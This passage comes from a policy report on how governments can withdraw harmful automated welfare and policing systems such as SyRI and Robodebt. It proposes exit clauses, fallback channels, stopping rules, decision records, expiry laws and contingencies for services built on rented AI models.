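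The figure for legal action includes nine city council votes to ban facial recognition or predictive policing. Redden and colleagues found only ten legal challenges. Eight succeeded, one was pending, and one ended when the government stopped the system before judicial review. More than half of the 61 systems concerned policing and law, and only 12 concerned welfare, mostly fraud detection.

There were also doubts within government in some of the cases from poorer states, but they had less effect. For example, the consultants' warning about Kenya's insurance formula did not delay its launch. Information alone therefore does not explain the difference, because officials also need a reason to act on it.

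*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms, including ones that failed. Twenty-four systems had ended, most of them because the organisation in charge chose to stop. Cases that went through courts or regulators took much longer, often years. In Idaho, an algorithm had cut people's care budgets, and their lawyers worked 2,000 hours and spent over $40,000 on experts to reach a settlement.

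Johnson and colleagues also found that stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to drop than software that other processes depended on. This makes it risky to compare the success rate in their study with the cases from poorer states, because turning off a chatbot, unlike turning off a welfare system, does not leave anyone without food.

### SyRI: a Dutch system that nobody depended on

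SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, was a Dutch government tool for finding welfare and tax fraud. It linked files on work, tax, housing, property and benefits, and flagged people for investigation. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The court thought SyRI's use was too hard for outsiders to understand and check, and declared that the law had no binding effect.

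Stopping SyRI was easy because no one received money through it. The Dutch state had started only five projects under the SyRI law since 2015, and the mayor of Rotterdam had already ended one of them. DutchNews.nl (2019) cited an earlier newspaper report that it was unclear whether SyRI had found any fraud in the other four areas. In the cost comparison, d was zero, so the court had no interruption in payments to weigh against the violation of privacy.

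The government had used the same fact to defend SyRI, stressing that a flag had no automatic legal consequences, according to Human Rights Watch's *Dutch Ruling a Victory for Rights of the Poor*. The lack of automatic consequences made the system seem less harmful, but also meant the state could do without it.

The SyRI ruling did not end automated fraud detection in the Netherlands. In *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) found that its immediate effects were limited because the judges ruled on one law, not on automated fraud detection in general. Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* later described similar profiling in dozens of low-income neighbourhoods, by some of the same agencies. The risk indicators included having a partner abroad or having had a baby while on welfare. The social affairs minister responded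 by announcing an external review.

The Dutch parliament also considered a bill that critics called "Super-SyRI", which would have allowed analysis of more data, including data from private parties (OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?*). In July 2025 the country's data protection authority told the tax office to replace two systems immediately and adjust four others. It had begun investigating because several systems resembled models already banned, according to MLex's *Dutch tax department must replace troublesome digital systems, data watchdog says* (2025). A rich state with strong courts can therefore also withdraw a system in name while continuing the practice.

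### Robodebt: years of error, then large repayments

Australia's Robodebt scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with the income they had reported while on benefits. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and spent the other six months unemployed. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, so the scheme would wrongly flag this person as having hidden income while on benefits.

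The scheme ran in various forms from 2015 to 2019 even though people could complain. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023) blames the government for "gaming" the tribunals that could review individual debts, and says other oversight bodies lacked real power. External tribunals corrected only about 0.05 percent of the debts. Judicial review and class actions ended the scheme.

Stopping Robodebt ended a debt-collection process but, like stopping SyRI, did not interrupt any benefits. Australia therefore had little practical reason to keep the scheme running while it looked for an alternative, although it had a financial reason to do so.

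Australia stands out for the money it paid back. In November 2020 the government agreed to repay A$751 million in unlawfully collected debts, plus A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. A royal commission condemned the robodebt scheme in 2023, and the claimants' lawyers then reopened the case. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation (Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*).

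SBS reported that the lawyers put the total redress at more than A$2.4 billion. The three sums add up to about A$1.3 billion, so the rest is probably unpaid debt that the government cancelled. Fixed payments were due to start in October 2026, and payments based on individual assessments will not begin until mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. People who missed the May 2026 registration deadline will get nothing from the new settlement.

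### Capacity or accountability?

Accountability here means that someone outside an agency can make it answer for its errors and change what it does. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that administrative capacity cannot replace accountability. The government had the staff, records and money to stop the scheme at any time, but the scheme continued for years because reviewers and tribunals could not force the government to act.

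South Africa had the opposite problem. Its social security agency, SASSA, faced exceptionally close scrutiny over its grants contract from March 2017, but a year later it still had no other way to pay grants in cash.

Accountability determines whether a government has to respond to a fault, and capacity determines how quickly it can stop the system without hurting the people who use it. The capacity needed can be narrow, as Jharkhand showed when it ended the cash pilot in a day.

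Part of the apparent gap between rich and poor states in withdrawing harmful systems comes from the kind of system involved. SyRI and Robodebt looked for fraud or debt but did not deliver benefits, which came through other channels. A fairer comparison for the poorer states is Arkansas, where an algorithm set the hours of home care for disabled people. After a court ruled it unlawful, officials had to scramble to find another way to allocate care, according to Johnson and colleagues. Michigan could stop its automated fraud assessments more easily because its staff could make them by hand.

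Richer states can also lose the ability to withdraw automated systems. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) argues that automation can erode a government's expertise until changing course becomes impractical. A Dutch commission quoted by NL Times acknowledged that ending data-driven profiling would significantly affect government agencies, but it wanted stronger safeguards.

Capacity probably matters most for redress. To repay Robodebt victims, Australia needed to know who had paid, how much and where to send the money, and its debt records contained most of this. Telangana did not even hear from the families who lost about 1.4 million ration cards. But good records do not lead to repayment without pressure. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people who sued and nothing to hundreds of others with similar losses, and most organisations in the study by Johnson and colleagues never revisited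 their algorithms' past decisions. The Dutch government did pay €30,000 to each family falsely accused in a separate childcare-benefit scandal, which had brought down the cabinet.

### The cases that nobody documents

All of this evidence comes from places where somebody could learn about a system and publish the findings. South Africa, Kenya, India and Jamaica have active courts and a fairly free press. Jordan is a partial exception, but its formula is known mainly because an international human rights group interviewed applicants and the World Bank published its loan documents. The table has no countries where officials keep such systems secret and judges rarely rule against the state.

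The studies of richer countries have the same problem. Redden and colleagues say that their list may be incomplete and that systems are hard to find where governments keep no public register. Johnson and colleagues searched in English, and 24 of their 40 cases come from the United States. They also chose cases with enough published material to build a timeline, and counted a product as abandoned if even one user had dropped it. The share of their cases counted as abandoned is therefore not an estimate of how often campaigns succeed.

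A list that contains only cancelled systems also can't show whether media coverage makes cancellation more likely. Critical media investigations contributed to 24 of the 61 cancellations, or 39 percent, but nobody has counted the comparable systems that stayed in use. If reporters had investigated 39 percent of those too, the figure would be no evidence of an effect.

Courts and journalists probably look more important in the known cases than they are, because lawsuits and investigations leave documents, while an official who quietly switches off a failing program may leave none. Secretive states may therefore have withdrawn more systems than is publicly known, and may also be running harmful ones that no outsider has examined.

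This bias affects the finding about fallback channels less, because that finding rests partly on the practical fact that people cannot collect a benefit if there is no working way to pay it. But the table may still overstate how consistently governments had a fallback before they withdrew a system. If a government shut down a payment system without a replacement in a district that no reporter or researcher visited, nobody would have recorded the case.

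## Arrangements made before launch that keep withdrawal possible

Jharkhand could end its cash pilot in a day because its ration shops happened to be open. A government can also plan such an exit, ideally before launch, when several suppliers still want the contract and nobody depends on the system. Writing an exit into a contract or a law is easy, but keeping it usable takes staff time every year, which weak administrations have little of.

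Two non-binding international texts cover many of these arrangements. The World Bank's *Technical Procurement Guidance for DPI and Integral Digital Services* (2026) advises borrowers on buying digital public infrastructure (DPI), meaning shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange. The Universal DPI Safeguards Initiative, which the UN technology envoy's office and the UN Development Programme launched in 2023, published a framework of about 300 recommended processes and practices in 2024. The UN framework divides a system's life into five stages, from conception to operations and maintenance, but has no stage for retiring the system.

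### Contract terms

The World Bank offers example clauses that borrowers can adapt:

| Subject | What the supplier must do |
|---|---|
| Data | Give the state a full copy on request, with the keys and passwords needed to read it |
| Software written for the state | Transfer ownership and hand over the source code |
| Off-the-shelf software | Grant a permanent licence, and deposit the code with a third party if it cannot or will not hand it over |
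| Documentation | Update it within 15 working days of any material change |
| Portability | Let the state export its data without help and hire other suppliers |
| Audit | Open its records and systems on ten working days' notice, or 48 hours for urgent security audits |

Under an escrow arrangement, an independent agent holds the source code. The agent releases it to the state if the supplier goes bankrupt, leaves a serious breach unrepaired or stops providing support, or when the contract ends. The supplier pays for this and will probably add the cost to its bid. A state can use the code only if it can find someone to run it, so the World Bank also asks for instructions that would let another competent firm rebuild the system.

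Kenya's health platform contract conflicts with most of these terms because it leaves ownership with the consortium and restricts rival systems. In South Africa the code mattered less, because SASSA needed someone to carry cash to pay points. The Constitutional Court had to rely on the constitution to establish that the contractor had a duty to keep paying. A contract could state that duty outright, for example by requiring the supplier to continue at the old price until a replacement works, for up to 12 months. The World Bank tells borrowers to consider transition assistance and "step-in rights", which let the state take over from a defaulting supplier, but gives no example clause for either.

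An agency can own its data on paper and still struggle to get it from the supplier. Boots (2021), who writes about government technology in Canada, has heard of organisations pleading with a supplier for their own data before a tender in which that supplier would compete. Older software often has no systematic way to export data. An agency can discover such problems early by requesting an export every year and having another firm use it to make payments in one small district.

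The World Bank suggests giving a bidder's handover plan 10 to 15 percent of the technical score and counting exit costs when comparing prices. The Universal DPI Safeguards Initiative's *F9.6 Encourage modular system design and support for multiple technologies* recommends contracts that let a government replace one module at a time. Someone then has to make the modules work together, and the World Bank advises governments with low capacity to get independent technical support first. An agency with few engineers may be safer with one supplier and strong exit terms than with several suppliers it cannot coordinate.

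Open-source software solves the licensing problem but leaves countries dependent on suppliers in other ways. Countries that adopt MOSIP, a free platform for national identity systems, typically still buy biometric matching software, scanners or cards from large suppliers.

The evidence for exit clauses comes mostly from contracts that lacked them. The World Bank published its example clauses only in April 2026, so there has been little time to test them in a real handover.

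### A fallback channel that people still use

A fallback works best if some people use it every month, because staff then know the procedure and the agency notices when it breaks. The Universal DPI Safeguards Initiative's *F3 Do not exclude* calls for everyone to have "a choice of channels (digital/non-digital)". The framework also recommends letting people get services without enrolling and keeping biometric checks optional.

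*F9.4 Adopt common standards, conduct regular system integration tests, and remove redundancies*, from the same Universal DPI Safeguards Initiative framework, recommends phasing out legacy systems and removing redundant operations. An agency can follow both recommendations by retiring an old database but keeping a counter where people can show a paper card. However, an official who wants to cut costs could read F9.4 as a reason to close the counter too.

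At 100 payments per clerk per day, paying 5 percent of South Africa's 15 million grant recipients by hand would take 375 clerks 20 days. These clerks could not pay everyone else if the main system stopped, but the agency would have trained staff and a working procedure that it could expand.

A cheaper emergency measure is to pay last month's recipients the same amount again. The agency needs only a saved list and a working way to send money, so this works better when the eligibility check is faulty than when the payment contractor has failed. It leaves out new applicants and pays some people who no longer qualify, so it can only cover a short gap.

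Finance ministries can reasonably object that a second channel uses scarce money and lets old forms of theft continue. The manual payments in Andhra Pradesh, for example, probably kept some fictitious recipients on the rolls. But the possible loss depends on how much money goes through the channel. If 5 percent of spending were paid manually and 30 percent of that leaked, roughly the rate in Andhra Pradesh's jobs programme without smartcards, the loss would be 1.5 percent of spending.

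Dishonest officials would try to push more payments through the manual channel, so the agency has to track the share of payments each office makes manually and visit some of the people recorded as paid. If 40 percent of fingerprints fail at an office, either the machine or the clerk is at fault, and the agency should visit the office to find out which. If the agency cannot do these checks, fraud is a serious objection to its running the manual channel, and a post office or bank might run it better. If the channel were closed altogether, honest people whose fingerprints do not work would lose their whole benefit.

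### A staged launch with a stopping rule

In a staged launch, some districts start first while the rest keep the old system. This limits the number of people a fault can hurt and lets researchers compare the two systems. A stopping rule sets in advance which result will pause the launch and who must order the pause.

The World Bank recommends phased delivery with tests that the supplier must pass before being paid. In one of its examples, 20 percent of the payment depends on the identity system working at least 99.5 percent of the time, and another 5 percent depends on 90 days of live operation without a top-severity incident caused by the system. A 99.5 percent standard still allows 3.6 hours of failure in a 30-day month, which could all happen on the morning when pensions are due.

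A system can also run without interruption while refusing eligible people, so the agency needs a separate test for missed benefits. Suppose that 3 percent of recipients went unpaid in a normal month before the launch. Each month the agency interviews 400 randomly chosen people in the first districts, and it pauses the system if 20 or more of them were eligible but unpaid. If the true rate is still 3 percent, this rule gives a false alarm in about 2 percent of months. If the rate has risen to 8 percent, the rule triggers a pause in about 99 percent of months.

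The survey would take 40 working days a month at ten interviews a day, which is the work of about two full-time interviewers. Sampling whole villages would save travel but require more interviews for the same accuracy. The sample has to come from the pre-launch list of recipients, because the new list would omit people the system wrongly deleted.

India's trials show that staged launches produce good evidence, but governments may not act on it. Jharkhand suspended its grain deductions because of protests rather than a measured error rate, and Kenya launched its insurance formula despite its consultants' warning. A stopping rule is stronger if the pause takes effect automatically and a named minister must give public reasons for overriding it.

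### Payment until a person has checked

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before ending their benefits. Under a similar rule in the US food stamp programme, a household that asks for a hearing in time generally keeps its benefit until the decision or the end of its current approval period. If it loses, it may have to repay the money.

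Haryana stopped 63,353 pensions, of which 44,050 belonged to eligible people. Continuing to pay everyone during the eligibility checks would have meant 19,303 wrong payments a month. If everyone receives the same amount and fewer than half of the people flagged are ineligible, paying during the checks sends less money to ineligible people than stopping would withhold from eligible ones.

Continuing payments during a review also shifts the cost of delay from recipients to the agency, which gives it a reason to hire reviewers. If payments stop first, a slow review saves the agency money. At ten reviews a day per officer, SASSA's planned 350,000 grant reviews would take 35,000 working days, or about a year's work for 160 full-time staff.

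Some overpaid money would be lost because poor households can rarely repay much. Rajasthan's opposite rule stops the pension first and pays arrears later, which protects the budget but leaves pensioners without the money in the meantime.

The rule does not help first-time applicants, who have no payment to continue. The agency could pay them provisionally when a database match is the only reason for refusal. The US food stamp programme does something similar for the poorest applicants, who can receive benefits within seven days, before officials have verified most of their details.

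### Records for reversing wrong decisions

To undo a faulty rule, an agency must be able to find everyone the rule affected. For each decision, it needs a record of the data used and their source, the rule version, the result, the date and the official responsible. It can then rerun the old cases with a corrected rule and calculate what it owes. The Universal DPI Safeguards Initiative recommends an auditable data trail for settling disputes, and the World Bank's data clause makes system logs the property of the state.

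Storing decision records is cheap. A system that makes 15 million decisions a month and keeps two kilobytes on each would produce 30 gigabytes a month, or 1.8 terabytes in five years, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Designing the records and protecting them costs more than storing them.

Deciding how long to keep records is harder. The European Union's AI Act requires the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, which would have been far too short for Robodebt. The World Bank's audit clause requires suppliers to keep their records for five years after the final payment.

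Keeping records for a long time can threaten privacy, which is why India's Supreme Court shortened the retention period for Aadhaar authentication records. An agency can reduce the conflict between privacy and paying arrears by keeping records of failed claims separate from records of where people authenticated. To pay a woman arrears, it needs to know that her claim failed in May and why, but not every shop where she gave a fingerprint.

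### Laws that expire

An expiry clause ends a legal power on a set date unless parliament renews it, so the government has to justify the power again to keep it. France used one in 2023 when it let police test software that analyses video of crowds around the Paris Olympics. The trial ended on 31 March 2025. Parliament had voted to extend it in a transport security law, but the Constitutional Council struck out the extension in April because it had too little to do with the original bill. The government then sought another extension in a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

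The clause stopped the French system, at least for a time, but no one needed that software to get food or money. In a benefits programme, the expiry date should end the automated check but not the benefit. The law should also specify which method replaces the check on that date, or parliament will face the same emergency South Africa's judges faced in 2017.

Renewal can become routine. South Africa has repeatedly extended its relief grant, and the income checks have continued. A clause requiring the agency to publish error rates some months before a renewal vote would give parliament more to examine. The agency would have to carry out a review every few years, which it could base on the same survey as the stopping rule.

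### Regulators that can suspend a system

A regulator can act sooner than a court if it has the power to stop a system while it investigates. Data protection laws are usually more useful here than AI laws, because they cover any use of personal data, including a simple income formula. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order AI businesses to stop or correct violations, but such a law may not apply to a government's regression formula or fixed matching rule.

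European regulators have used such powers against public bodies. In April 2021 Portugal's data protection authority gave the national statistics institute 12 hours to stop sending census data to the United States through Cloudflare, an American internet company. The institute suspended Cloudflare's service and continued the census. The Dutch authority's 2025 order to the tax office is another example.

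In May 2023, Kenya's data commissioner told Worldcoin, a private project that offered cryptocurrency for iris scans, to stop collecting data. The project continued until the government suspended it in August. In May 2025 the High Court ordered it to delete Kenyans' biometric data under the commissioner's supervision. No court had ordered such a deletion for Huduma Namba, the government's digital ID scheme. These orders were probably easier to enforce against a foreign company than they would be against a ministry that helps set the regulator's budget.

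South Africa's Information Regulator can order a public body to stop processing personal data, but an appeal normally suspends the order. In November 2024 the regulator told the education department not to publish school-leaving results in newspapers. The department appealed and published them in January, and the High Court later set the order aside. Under the same rule, a department could keep a faulty benefit check running for months by appealing.

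A regulator also risks cutting off payments if it bans all processing at once. It could instead forbid the agency from refusing or removing anyone because of the faulty check, while letting payments continue. This limited suspension needs no new payment channel, but the agency still needs money for the extra recipients.

### Services built on rented AI models

Some governments now build services on large language models that run on a foreign company's computers. The agency running the service sends each request over the internet and pays for the answer. It has no copy of the model, so escrow and source code clauses for its own software do not help if it loses access to the model.

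On 12 June 2026, Anthropic, an American AI company, received a US export-control order to cut off foreign nationals, both inside and outside the United States, from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the company could not practically separate foreign nationals from other users of a shared service, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

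The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the company said it would begin restoring access the next day (Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026)). A foreign agency using either model would have lost access without notice for 19 days. A contract with Anthropic could not have prevented this, because the company had to obey its own government. It is unclear whether any public service failed. Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days, so few agencies could have depended on it.

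*US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down* (Whitford, Patel and Newman, 2026) reported that the order revived debate in India and Europe about relying on foreign suppliers. *Dependence Day?* (French AI and Digital Council, 2026) described the order as a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal.

Suppliers also routinely withdraw models. Diia.AI, the assistant on Ukraine's public services portal, Diia, advises people on more than 200 services. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation announced in October 2025 that the assistant ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash (*Uniting with Global Tech Leaders for AI Development*, 2025). Google Cloud set the model's retirement date for 1 June 2026, less than eight months after the announcement. Requests to the model typically return an error after that date. It is unclear which model the assistant uses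 now.

By March 2026, more than 200,000 people had used Diia.AI and obtained over 6,000 certificates through it, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically*. Losing the assistant would be an inconvenience if people could still order the same certificates through the portal's ordinary forms. The harm would be much greater if the assistant were the only way to apply, or if a ministry used a rented model to decide claims and had moved its caseworkers elsewhere.

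The cheapest protection is a second model that the agency has already tested. Anthropic's other models all stayed available in June, so a customer could have switched to one of them, though a wider order could have removed those too. A model from another country would reduce that risk. Because a different model may treat the same claim differently, the agency should keep a few hundred past cases with agreed answers and test the replacement on them before using it.

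An agency gets stronger protection by downloading a model with openly released weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), because the developer cannot switch off the copy. The agency then needs suitable computers and people to run them. If it rents the computers from a foreign cloud company, it depends on that company instead of the developer. CDPI's technical advice on public digital systems recommends designs that can move between cloud providers. Ukraine is developing its own national language model, but few poorer states could afford to do the same.

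Governments can also limit what the rented model does. Rwanda has signed a three-year agreement with Anthropic covering health, education and public services (Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation's *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*), and its government developers will use the company's coding tools. If Anthropic withdrew those tools, the developers would work more slowly, but existing software could keep running as long as it did not call the model. A ministry could likewise use a model to help write and test an eligibility rule, then run the finished rule on its own computers.
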